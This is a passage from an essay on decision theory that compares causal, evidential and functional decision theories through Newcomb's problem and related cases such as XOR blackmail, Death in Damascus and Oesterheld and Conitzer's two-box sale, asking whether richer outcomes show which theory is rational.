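Yudkowsky quotes this exchange in his blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, which he wrote before he had published a theory of his own, and he is not satisfied with Rachel's answer. He holds that a rational person never envies someone else's "mere choices". If the predictor rewarded a gene, Rachel could reasonably envy Irene her gene. But this predictor rewards everyone who he thinks will refuse the $1,000, however they reach that decision. All that Irene has and Rachel lacks, apart from the money, is a disposition to choose differently.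 If Rachel envies that, Yudkowsky thinks she should simply make the choice she envies. (Whether this makes Newcomb's problem a fair test is a further question, which a later section takes up.)

Yudkowsky's reply does separate Irene from the blue-eyed players, who have something no decision could give a person. But Rachel can still distinguish, as causalists do, between being disposed to refuse the $1,000 when the psychologist examined her and refusing it now, which can only leave her $1,000 poorer. The psychologist predicts so well that the disposition and the refusal nearly always go together, and Yudkowsky treats them as a single thing to envy. Rachel has no reason to do the same unless she already thinks her choice should be judged by everything that goes with it.

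The same distinction answers another of Yudkowsky's challenges. He asks whether a two-boxer would spend an extra hour looking for an argument that would convince her to take only one box, since she would find the box full if she succeeded. He finds it odd to want a reason for a particular conclusion instead of wanting to know which conclusion is right. But a consistent causal decision theorist standing in front of the boxes doesn't want to be convinced, because the contents are settled and a convincing argument would lose her $1,000. She would have wanted such an argument before the prediction, when it could still have earned her $1 million.

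### What counts as an opportunity

The causalist's reply depends on the claim that a two-boxer who found an empty box never had an opportunity to get the million. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that anyone who accepts a common judgment about Frankfurt cases cannot also make this claim. In a Frankfurt case, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a man decides on his own to do something, unaware that someone is watching who would have forced him to do it if he had shown any sign of deciding otherwise. Many philosophers say that he had no opportunity to do anything else.

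The man in fact gave no sign of deciding otherwise. If he had decided differently, still without any sign beforehand, the watcher would have done nothing and the man would have done as he liked. To say that he had no alternative, one has to suppose that a different decision would have come with different signs. But if the same is true of a two-boxer, the predictor would have noticed those signs and filled the box. The objection affects only causalists who accept the usual description of Frankfurt cases.

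Both sides can agree that a fair comparison of wealth should be between people who differ only in what they choose and in whatever their choice makes a difference to. That rules out comparing blue-eyed players with everyone else. But it doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, because "makes a difference to" is ambiguous. It may cover only what a choice causes, or also what the choice is evidence for. These two readings correspond to the two ways of grouping players in the previous section.

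The ambiguity also undermines the argument for CDT that rational people choose according to the difference their choices make, because one-boxers can accept that claim and interpret it in their own way.

### Two transparent boxes

Gibbard and Harper had a stronger argument against judging choices by wealth, and Gallow uses it early in his dialogue between Erica, the one-boxer, and Chloe, the two-boxer. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. The predictor put $1 million in the left box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Erica and Chloe both saw an empty left box. Another player, Fred, saw $1 million in his, took it, and left the $1,000 in the other box.

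Erica agrees that Fred made a mistake, since he could see both sums and left one behind. But Fred ended up richer than Erica, so Chloe asks why his wealth doesn't show that he was rational if Erica's wealth shows that she was. People who leave the visible $1,000 will generally be richer than people who take it, because the predictor fills the left box for them. Yet both CDT and EDT tell the player to take both boxes, because once she has seen what is in the left box, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and taking both gets her exactly $1,000 more.

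Erica answers that she and Fred faced different choices. Two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires, but Fred could see a million where she could see nothing. She and Chloe had the same evidence about the opaque box in the final round, so she thinks it is fair to compare their winnings.

This is Ahmed's rule of comparing only people who have the same information. Schwarz reports that Ahmed accordingly reads "foreseeably" in the argument as referring to what the agent can foresee from the evidence she has when she chooses. Someone who sees that the box is empty cannot foresee getting a million dollars whatever she does, so she isn't passing up a foreseeable gain by taking the $1,000.

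The players may also have different evidence in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. Followers of CDT and EDT usually know which theory they follow, so, as Weatherson points out, the causalist expects her opaque box to be empty and the evidentialist expects hers to be full. Ahmed has objected that in one of Wells's examples the two kinds of agent have different evidence about their own later choices. Weatherson replies that if such differences make a comparison unfair, the argument from wealth fails in Newcomb's problem, the case its defenders designed it for. An evidentialist might say that the players are equally well informed until they start deliberating, but she would then have to explain why that is the moment that matters.

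Defenders of FDT cannot use the same-evidence reply. On FDT, at least in the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the player should leave the $1,000 even when she can see the million. FDT's followers usually see a full box and take home $1 million, while followers of CDT and EDT usually see an empty one and take home $1,000. This comparison favors FDT, but it is between people who have seen different things. Among people who see a full box, those who take both get $1,001,000 and those who follow FDT get $1,000,000, so FDT does worse by the same-evidence rule used to defend Erica.

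A defender of FDT therefore has to deny that Fred made a mistake, and to say that people who see a full box and people who see an empty one face the same problem in the relevant sense. Schwarz finds it unclear how FDT's supporters would decide, in general, which problems are the same.

Wells describes a variant that makes Erica's position look less stable. The player may look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. A causalist looks and takes both boxes. An evidentialist foresees that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and that the box will then probably be empty. If she doesn't look, she will take one box and probably find it full. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, she will pay up to $799,000 not to look, the difference between Erica's average winnings and Chloe's.

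Evidentialists still end up richer than causalists in this game, as long as the fee is below that limit. But people who look without paying and then take one box anyway end up the richest. Wells calls their theory "insane", though FDT recommends this behaviour. Someone who abandons CDT for EDT because evidentialists are richer needs to explain why the same argument should not make them abandon EDT.

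### Three attempts to equalise opportunities

Chloe does not want to give up the idea that rational people tend to do well. In the rest of the dialogue, she looks for a way to compare long-run winnings that gives both players the same opportunities. All of her proposals concern choices between two options.

Chloe proposes that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the long run that the chooser can expect, given her choice. In Chloe's long run, the opaque box is full 10% of the time, so taking both boxes earns her $101,000 on average, and taking one would have earned her $100,000. In Erica's, the box is full 90% of the time, so taking one box earns her $900,000 on average, and taking both would have earned her $901,000. By this test, one-boxing is irrational and two-boxing is not.

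Erica then recalls a game with two doors, one black and one white. A predictor put $100 behind whichever door she predicted the player would not choose, and her predictions were right 80% of the time. Someone who always chooses black finds the money 20% of the time, so she averages $20. Choosing white on those same occasions would have averaged $80. The same is true with the colours reversed, so both choices fail Chloe's test. Chloe could accept that there is no rational choice in this game, as Harper has, but she would prefer not to.

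Chloe's next idea comes from how she felt while deciding. Whenever she leaned towards black, the money seemed more likely to be behind white, and vice versa. She stopped wavering only when she was equally likely to choose either. She therefore proposes to judge strategies, which may choose each option with a certain probability, and to count a strategy as irrational if another would earn more in the long run. If she chooses each door half the time, the money will be behind each door half the time. She calculates that every strategy would then average $50, so hers is rational because no other would earn more.

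However, Erica points out that Chloe would not average $50. The producers banned coins and dice, so whatever settles Chloe's choice is in her brain, and the predictor has seen a scan of it. When the money is behind the black door, Chloe will choose black only 20% of the time, and her real average is $20.

Chloe got $50 by forgetting that she is predictable. But she cannot correct the figures for the other strategies in the same way. If the money is behind each door half the time and the predictor is right 80% of the time about each choice, the player must be choosing each door half the time. If someone always chose black while the money was still behind each door half the time, she would find it half the time, so the predictor would be no better than chance at predicting her. The comparison is therefore between one player whom the predictor can predict and others whom the predictor can't.

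Chloe proposes to make things equal again by treating herself as unpredictable too, ignoring any connection between the choices her strategy produces and where the money is. In choices between two options, this gives the same results as a version of CDT, defended by Joyce and other philosophers, in which the agent deliberates until her choice probabilities settle.

Erica answers with a game involving two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expects the player to take Y, and is empty otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time. If Chloe takes X with probability *x*, X contains the money with probability 0.1*x* + 0.9(1 − *x*). The two envelopes look equally good when that probability is 20%, which happens when *x* is 7/8. Ignoring her predictability, Chloe calculates that every strategy then averages $20, so none beats taking X seven times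 in eight.

But the money is in X only 10% of the time when Chloe takes it, so her real average is 1/8 × $20 + 7/8 × 0.1 × $100 = $11.25. Erica takes Y every time and makes $20. When Erica asks why she isn't rich, Chloe can't truthfully say that she did as well as anyone could have in her long run, because she could have had $20 every time by taking Y. Chloe concedes that what she would have earned if she were unpredictable is irrelevant to how she should choose when she knows she is predictable.

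### Judging choices by the wealth they create

Chloe now gives up looking for a single long run in which to compare two players. Instead, she uses the previous section's measure of wealth creation to assess each player in that player's own long run. By her new test, a choice is irrational if the alternative would create more wealth, or destroy less, in its own long run. She applies this test to the three games.

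| Choice | Average received | Average from the alternative in the same long run | Wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

The door game is no longer a problem. Choosing either door destroys $60, so the loss is unavoidable and either choice is permissible, but one-boxing destroys $1,000 that the player could have kept.

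In the envelope game, Chloe must now recommend X, which brings $10 on average, over Y, which brings a certain $20. Erica finds this silly. Chloe replies that someone who takes Y expects X to contain $90 on average, and so wastes $70 she could have had, whereas someone who takes X wastes only $10. She accepts that being rational can leave people poorer, and she thinks it does so here.

Chloe's position is at least consistent. She can answer "why ain'cha rich?" by saying that riches were never the right measure. But that answer is harder to defend in the envelope game than in Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer can point to $1,000 that she would otherwise have lacked. Someone who takes X in the envelope game expects, even by her own causal reckoning, to be $10 poorer than if she had taken Y. Her only defence is that taking Y would have given her more to regret.

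Erica still thinks she deserves credit for the millions. She accepts that leaving the thousands behind didn't cause the predictor to give her the millions, but it is evidence that the millions are there, and she thinks this is enough. On her view, a choice creates whatever wealth it is good evidence for. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky is suspicious of any attempt to define the winner as someone other than the person with the most utility. He suggests that the same kind of reasoning would allow one to say that people who refuse to jump off cliffs have an unfair advantage over people who jump.

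The cliff example doesn't test Chloe's measure, which would count the harm because jumping causes it. Still, Yudkowsky's suspicion is understandable, because after three other measures had failed, Chloe kept revising until she found one that favoured two-boxing without making both doors wrong choices. Erica's measure is simpler, but it credits the player with money that she agrees the player did nothing to bring about.

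### A game that evidentialists lose

Weatherson describes a game in which evidentialists earn less than followers of the theory Chloe ends up with, which Gallow defends elsewhere under his own name. He doesn't try to explain away the wealth of one-boxers. He has to compare evidentialists with followers of a particular causal theory because causal decision theorists agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about games like the doors and envelopes. In those games, some side with EDT and others say that either choice is permissible.

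In Weatherson's game, the player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". An opponent who hasn't seen the coin hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. The opponent is an almost perfect predictor and has already predicted what the player would announce after heads and after tails. If he can't learn anything about the coin from the announcement, or didn't expect it, he guesses at random. The player's payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows.

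| Coin and announcement | Opponent guesses heads | Opponent guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends "Up". After tails, the payoffs depend on what the opponent has predicted. If he expects "Up" after tails as well, he will guess at random, so "Up" is worth 34 on average and "Down" is worth 22. If he expects "Down" after tails, he will take "Up" to mean heads and "Down" to mean tails, so "Up" is worth 40 and "Down" is worth 44.

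EDT assumes that the prediction will match the choice. It compares 34 for "Up" with 44 for "Down" and recommends "Down". Gallow's theory compares how much each announcement adds. "Up" adds 12 (34 instead of 22) and "Down" adds 4 (44 instead of 40), so the theory recommends "Up".

The evidentialist therefore gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. The follower of Gallow's theory says "Up" every time, so the opponent learns nothing and guesses at random. Her average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127. If greater average wealth shows that a theory is correct, this case counts against EDT.

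Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is right, since its followers still do worse in Newcomb's problem. He thinks arguments from wealth prove too much, because they favour different theories in different games. He also shows that the winner can depend on something irrelevant to the decision. If the payoff of 400 were below 60, the evidentialist would have the higher average. But that payoff is available only after heads, when both players say "Up" anyway, and they disagree only about what to announce after tails.

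An evidentialist could reply that we should consider players who have seen tails separately from those who have seen heads. After tails she gets 44 and her rival gets 34, so by the same-evidence rule she has chosen better. She loses overall because she would say "Down" after tails, which lets the opponent recognise heads when she says "Up". This reply is consistent, but she can no longer defend her theory simply by saying that its followers end up richer, because in this game they end up poorer.

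Weatherson limits his conclusion to theories that, like EDT and Gallow's, judge what to do after tails only by what can still happen after tails. An agent who chose a whole policy in advance would say "Up" throughout when the large payoff is 400, but switch to "Down" after tails if that payoff fell below 60. She would never earn less than either of the other two players in this game. Weatherson accepts that defenders of theories that choose whole policies can still appeal to wealth despite his argument. He thinks these theories fail in other cases, especially when the agent knows that a usually reliable predictor has made a mistake.

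## Other cases in which a theory foreseeably loses money

One-boxers' wealth proves little as long as causalists can say that the predictor gave them better opportunities. Critics of each theory have therefore looked for cases where its followers have the same opportunities as everyone else but still end up poorer.

### Betting after a forecast

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised a case of this kind against EDT. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of baseball games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. The agent must bet on one of the teams before each game. Before she bets, a forecaster who is never wrong tells her whether her bet will win, but not which team will win. The blog post *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds* tabulates the payoffs both by winning team and by whether the bet wins.

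| | Yankees win | Red Sox win | Her bet wins | Her bet loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 | $2 | −$1 |

An evidentialist uses the last two columns, because she knows which one applies. The Red Sox bet is better in both, since she would win $2 instead of $1 or lose $1 instead of $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and averages 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 a game. A causalist uses the first two columns, because her bet has no effect on the game. She can't infer which team will win from the forecast alone, so she bets on the Yankees and averages 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70.

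In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He argues that standard EDT violates this principle and standard CDT does not. In the baseball case, the evidentialist prefers to bet on the Yankees until the forecaster speaks, but she knows that she will then prefer to bet on the Red Sox whatever he says.

Wells reports Ahmed and Price's reply that the argument conflates two points in time. Before the forecast, the evidentialist expects the Yankees to be the better bet, and EDT doesn't imply otherwise. After it, EDT recommends the Red Sox, but by then she correctly expects that bet to be better. People who bet on the Red Sox do $1 better than the others whichever forecast they have heard, since they get $2 rather than $1 if they have heard that they will win, and lose $1 rather than $2 if they have heard that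 they will lose.

So Red Sox bettors do better in each group but worse overall, because 90% of them hear that they will lose, while 90% of Yankees bettors hear that they will win. Two-boxers defend themselves in the same way, but the evidentialist has an advantage over them here because she knows which group she is in when she chooses.

Wells points out that CDT's profit of $0.70 depends on the causalist having no opinion about which bet she will make. Suppose she hears that she will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees. She must then expect the Red Sox to win, so under CDT she should bet on the Red Sox. But if she expects to do that, she must expect the Yankees to win. Wells considers a version in which she can pay a small fee before the series to silence the forecaster. A causalist who foresees her own indecision pays it, as an evidentialist does, and ends up no richer than the evidentialist.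 In the published version of *No Regrets*, Arntzenius calls both theories unsatisfactory.

FDT's rule, in the version that chooses whole policies, implies betting on the Yankees. No policy affects who wins the games, and always betting on the Yankees averages $1.40 more than always betting on the Red Sox. Switching teams according to the forecast isn't possible, since in some games no forecast would then be true.

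### A coin toss with equal opportunities

Wells wanted a case in which CDT's advice doesn't waver and nobody can complain about her opportunities. He starts from his earlier coin-toss game, with a $6,000 check or a $4,000 bill in a box that the player may take for free or buy for $3,000. He then adds a predictor who forecasts whether she will pay for the box, and who controls a light:

- If the box contains the check and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on.
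- If the box contains the bill and he expects her to pay, he turns the light off.
- Otherwise, he tosses a coin to decide.

The player may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. With a perfect predictor, the evidential expected values before any fee are as follows.

| What she sees | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
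| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| She doesn't look | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

If the light is on and she pays, the predictor must have expected her to pay, and he then turns the light on only when the box contains the check, so paying is very good news. If the light is off and she takes the box for free, it must contain the bill, so paying is again the better news. The evidentialist foresees that she will pay $3,000 for nothing if she looks, so she pays the $2,000 fee instead, takes the box for free, and averages −$1,000. The causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and averages $1,000. One can derive the same choice for an FDT agent, since no policy affects the first coin and paying for the box only wastes money.

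Evidentialists and causalists find the check equally often in this game, because a coin flip determines the contents before the predictor acts. An evidentialist therefore cannot attribute ending up poorer to having had worse opportunities, as a two-boxer can in Newcomb's problem.

She can say that she loses only because she can't bind herself in advance. If she could commit herself to looking at the light and then taking the box for free, according to EDT she should make that commitment. Wells answers that causalists can't bind themselves either, so this inability doesn't explain why they do better.

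Ahmed objects that the players have different evidence when they decide whether to pay the fee, since only the evidentialist expects to waste $3,000 if she looks. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that the players do not face the same decision. But their evidence differs only because one expects to follow EDT later and the other expects to follow CDT. It seems reasonable to count this against a theory meant to guide more than one choice, although it doesn't show that EDT gives bad advice in any single choice.

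### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares use a simpler case against EDT, which Soares and Fallenstein published in 2015. A homeowner hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. He sends the letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house is free of termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. The letter explains all this. (XOR is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two".)

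An evidentialist who receives the letter pays because, given the letter, paying means she has no termites and refusing means she does. Under both CDT and FDT, she should refuse, because paying does nothing about termites. A causalist thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and the predictor would have been wrong, whereas an FDT agent thinks that if she had been going to pay, the letter would not have come.

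Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and that the predictor never errs.

| | House has termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss, all homeowners | Average loss, those who receive the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 | $1,000 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

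Over all homeowners, payers do worse by $990 on average, because they pay $1,000 99% of the time. Among homeowners who receive the letter, payers do better by $999,000. Both figures are correct. They differ because the letter goes to 99 payers in 100, all with sound houses, and to one refuser in 100, always with termites. Whether EDT does better depends on which group one averages over, and the money alone doesn't determine which group is right.

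The evidentialist can say that she has received the letter, so she should compare herself with other people who have received it. Ahmed uses the same rule to defend one-boxing, and it supports her here. But the comparison also makes her easy to exploit. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that any competent predictor who knows she follows EDT can extract money from her by sending carefully worded good news. The tickle defence doesn't help, because she pays even if she knows her own desires perfectly and knows that she will pay.

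### Paying to hear bad news more often

In XOR blackmail, the evidentialist can at least point to a group of people among whom payers are better off. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case in which she can't. They want to show that Lewis was right that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". They think Newcomb's problem doesn't show this, because FDT also recommends one-boxing there, and not for the sake of good news.

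In their example, kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether John will be tortured or released. They then flash a light in each of two rounds, and erase his memory of the first round before the second. If he is going to be tortured, the light is red 90% of the time and green 10% of the time. If he is going to be released, these odds are reversed. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. John is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

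If John is someone who doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, the light may be red only because he paid in the previous round, so it is weaker evidence. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that his probability of torture is then about 86.7%. John cares far more about torture than about a dollar, so under EDT he should pay. Under CDT and FDT he should keep his money, since nothing he does now can affect the coin.

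Payers and non-payers are tortured equally often. Among 1,000 people who refuse to pay, there will be about 1,000 red flashes, 900 of them seen by people who are going to be tortured. Among 1,000 payers, there will be about 1,090 red flashes, 945 of them seen by people who are going to be tortured. Paying lowers the proportion from 90% to about 87% only because it leads to more red flashes. Payers do better only when we average over flashes, and a better average of that kind benefits no one.

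An evidentialist could deny that John's uncertainty about which round he is in should affect his view of the coin in this way. On one such view of evidence, EDT doesn't tell him to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein answer this by making the light bright in one round and dim in the other, at random, so that John never has the same experience twice. The 86.7% figure comes from that version. The evidentialist could also require that a choice still look best once the agent has settled on it, which would plausibly change the verdict. Isaacs and Levinstein reject this requirement because in some problems it rules out every option.

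### Death in Damascus and the dollar coin

CDT also has problems. In a story that Gibbard and Harper made famous among decision theorists, a man in Damascus meets Death, who tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, but Death's appointment book is based on perfect predictions, so Death will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000,000 and the journey costs $1,000.

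FDT tells him to stay, since he will die in either city and can at least save the $1,000. One can derive the same advice from EDT. CDT gives no stable advice, because if he expects to stay, he expects Death in Damascus and wants to leave, but once he expects to leave, he wants to stay.

On Joyce's version of CDT, the man deliberates until this back-and-forth settles into an equilibrium. Let *q* be his probability that Death will be in Damascus. He values staying at (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 and fleeing at *q* × $1,000,000 − $1,000. These are equal when *q* is 50.05%, so he ends up 50.05% confident that he will stay. He then values either option at $499,500. But he always dies, and he spends $1,000 on fleeing nearly half the time, so he loses about $500 on average.

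Suppose someone offers him a coin for $1. It is truly random, so even Death can't predict how it will land. If the man uses it to choose his city, he will survive half the time and travel half the time, so buying and tossing the coin is worth $500,000 − $500 − $1 = $499,499 on average. Evidentialists and FDT agents buy it. But at equilibrium the causalist values his options at $499,500 without the coin, so he doesn't buy it. If he hasn't reached equilibrium, he values one of the two cities even more, so he doesn't buy it then either. He refuses to pay $1 for an even chance of survival, although he fully believes that he will die without the coin.

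He can't defend himself by saying that he was never offered a chance to survive, since he could have bought the coin at the same price as everyone else. He can say that whichever city he dies in, he would have been safe in the other. Gibbard and Harper take this view of the original story, in which every choice turns out to be wrong. But when the coin is for sale, buying it does not always turn out wrong, and CDT gives him no reason to buy it.

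### Two boxes and the option to walk away

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a case that needs only a moderately good predictor, not one with Death's perfect foresight. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

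If he buys a box, it contains the $3 only 25% of the time, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average. He loses nothing by walking away. EDT tells him to walk away, and Oesterheld and Conitzer say that other theories that recommend one-boxing, including FDT, do too.

Under CDT, he should buy a box. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both boxes, so at least one of them contains $3. The boxes' probabilities of containing $3 therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of at least 50%. By CDT's calculation, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Once he has paid, he will agree with the seller that his box is probably empty.

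The option to walk away makes this a harder case for causalists than Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who finds an empty box can say that no option open to her would have got her more than $1,000. The buyer could have walked away, which was worth exactly $0 whatever the seller predicted. He does worse than that on average by buying, so he can see that he has done badly without comparing himself with luckier people. The seller also profits from his mistake, which gives her a reason to create the situation, whereas nobody has much reason to give away millions by setting up Newcomb's problem.

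A causalist can still appeal to differences in opportunity. The seller usually foresees which people will walk away and fills both boxes for them, so by causal reckoning they pass up a profit of $2. In Newcomb's problem, the causalist says that he used poor opportunities well. Here, though, he has to say that the people who walked away came out ahead of him despite using excellent opportunities badly.

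Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several other replies. The first is that nobody could predict the buyer, but the seller doesn't need much skill. If she can predict 55% of the time which box he will take, she can put $2.20 in the other one. He will think the better-looking box is worth at least $1.10, but the box he takes will be worth $0.99 to him on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

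The buyer could also toss a coin that the seller can't predict, which would turn his average loss into a profit. Standard CDT permits this only when the boxes look equally good to him, and even then doesn't require it. If the seller empties the boxes when she sees him toss a coin, no causalist will toss one. If the buyer deliberates to equilibrium, as Joyce recommends, both boxes appear to offer a profit of $0.50. He therefore still buys one, and he still loses if the seller can foresee which box he settles on.

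The remaining options are to accept the loss or to revise CDT. Accepting the loss is consistent, but it requires the buyer to deny that his well-founded forecast of losing money is a reason not to buy. Revising CDT may work, if someone can find a version that recommends not buying here and still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A causalist knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays, though he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. This is very close to Wells's case against EDT, in which the evidentialist also pays to keep her later self from following her theory. An evidentialist loses nothing in Oesterheld and Conitzer's case, though she can't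 bind herself on Monday either. So if the causalist says that he lost only because he couldn't bind himself, Wells's answer to the evidentialist's excuse works just as well against his.

### Newcomb University

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) presents the parallel between the two sides as a short comic play. A potential donor called Neutra visits Professor Causey, who keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets and getting shocked. The outlets scan the brain of anyone who approaches and predict whether she will touch them. If an outlet predicts that she will, it shocks her if she does and gives her a slightly worse shock if she doesn't. If it predicts that she won't, it plays a pleasant melody if she touches it and otherwise does nothing. Causey explains that touching the outlet is better either way. But he has never heard the melody, and visitors who don't touch the outlets never get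 shocked.

Neutra then visits Professor Evidentia, who aims a stun gun at her, intending to help. Last week, a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would fire. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave Neutra 20 shocks then. Neutra remembers whether she was shocked and knows that a shock now can't help her. Evidentia covers her ears when Neutra tries to tell her what happened, because after hearing either answer, Evidentia would see no point in firing, and the device would have predicted that and shocked Neutra 20 times.

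Both professors face a version of Newcomb's problem. Causey acts like a two-boxer and Evidentia like a one-boxer. Each has a familiar defence. Causey can say that every outcome open to someone like him includes a shock, so he is right to choose the milder one. Evidentia can say that readers condemn her because they take the point of view of Neutra, who knows something she doesn't. Neutra thinks both professors are "bonkers", and they ask her what decision rule condemns them both.

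Elga doesn't think we should look for one. He suspects that the details of the stories mislead us in at least one of the cases. Readers may assume, for example, that Causey's outlets are ordinary outlets and that Evidentia's device is a smoke detector. He concludes that defenders of either theory need to explain why the opposite verdict is so tempting, as well as argue for their own.

FDT is not the rule Neutra is looking for. Both stories involve a predictor, so we can derive that an FDT agent would leave the outlets alone and fire the stun gun. She wouldn't need to cover her ears, because she would fire even if she already knew that the visitor had not been shocked last week. The same reasoning leads her to leave a visible $1,000 next to a visible million.

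### Why these losses are not yet support for TDT

A defender of FDT can fairly point out that the theory avoids all the losses in the cases with money at stake. On average across everyone who faces each problem, FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in the baseball bets, Wells's game, XOR blackmail, Death in Damascus with the coin for sale, and the offer of two boxes.

However, other theories can match this record. Isaacs and Levinstein mention Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, on which, roughly, an agent should do whatever she would have wanted, at the start of her life, to bind herself to do. Such an agent would have bound herself to bet on the Yankees, ignore the light, refuse the blackmailer, buy the coin and walk away from the boxes. The theory does not rely on the distinctive and disputed part of TDT and FDT, their claims about what would have happened if a computation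 had given a different output.

It is also unclear whether TDT does as well as FDT in these cases. FDT's success with the baseball bets and Wells's light depends on choosing a policy without first updating on the forecast or the light. TDT, as Yudkowsky presented it in 2010, lets the agent update her beliefs as evidence comes in. If she first accepts that her bet will lose, and then asks which output of her decision procedure would be best given that the forecaster is never wrong, she will prefer losing $1 on the Red Sox to losing $2 on the Yankees. A defender of TDT would have to show why she shouldn't reason this way.

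These cases were also designed to make CDT or EDT lose, and a theory can easily do well in cases designed to make its rivals lose. Even in XOR blackmail, FDT has a better average outcome than EDT only if the average includes homeowners who never received the letter. Among those who received it, followers of FDT lose $1,000,000 each and followers of EDT lose $1,000.

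## Which decision problems are a fair test

Anyone can invent a problem in which the followers of a given decision theory do badly. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. The rule is hopeless in most situations, but its followers would do better than those of CDT, EDT and FDT if a reliable predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. Nobody would take this as a reason to choose alphabetically. Since no theory can do best in every problem, anyone who compares theories by their results has to decide which problems count.

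A two-boxer may say that Newcomb's problem favours one-boxers in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we already know from other problems that alphabetical choosing is a bad rule, so we can dismiss its one success as a fluke. We have no such independent knowledge about one-boxing, because whether it is rational is the question under discussion. They add that the alphabetical predictor responds to how people reach their decisions, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes they will take. Someone who takes one box on an astrologer's advice will still find the million if the predictor foresaw the choice.

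To show that Newcomb's problem is a fair test, a one-boxer has to rely on the point about what the predictor responds to.

### Actions and decisions

Yudkowsky had already based a definition on that point in 2010. He calls a problem "decision-determined" if the payoffs depend on nothing about the agent except what she does, or would decide, in that problem. A problem is "action-determined" if the payoffs depend on nothing about her except acts she has already performed. In both cases, the payoffs may also depend on chance and her surroundings.

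Deciding whether to carry an umbrella is an action-determined problem, because whether the agent gets wet depends on the weather and on whether she has the umbrella. Newcomb's problem is not action-determined, because the predictor fills the box before the agent acts, based on what she is going to decide. But it is decision-determined, because the predictor treats two people the same if they would decide alike.

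| Problem | What matters about the agent | Action-determined? | Decision-determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying an umbrella | Whether she carries it | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem | What she takes and what she was going to decide | No | Yes |
| Nozick's original version | The same, and whether she leaves it to chance | No | Not strictly |
| Rewards for alphabetical choosers | How she reaches her decision | No | No |
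| Smoking lesion | Whether she smokes and whether she has the lesion | Only if the lesion counts as part of her surroundings | Only if the lesion counts as part of her surroundings |

Nozick's 1969 version of Newcomb's problem fails the test because, in a footnote, he has the predictor also leave the box empty if she foresees that the player will let something like a coin toss decide. Someone who takes one box because a coin landed heads then gets nothing, while someone who does so deliberately gets the million.

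One could repair this by counting "toss a coin" as a third option, so that the payoff again depends only on which option the player chooses. But counting "choose alphabetically" as an option would then make the alphabetical predictor fair too. Tossing a coin is a visible act, unlike reasoning alphabetically, but the definition still needs a rule for distinguishing a decision from the way of reaching it.

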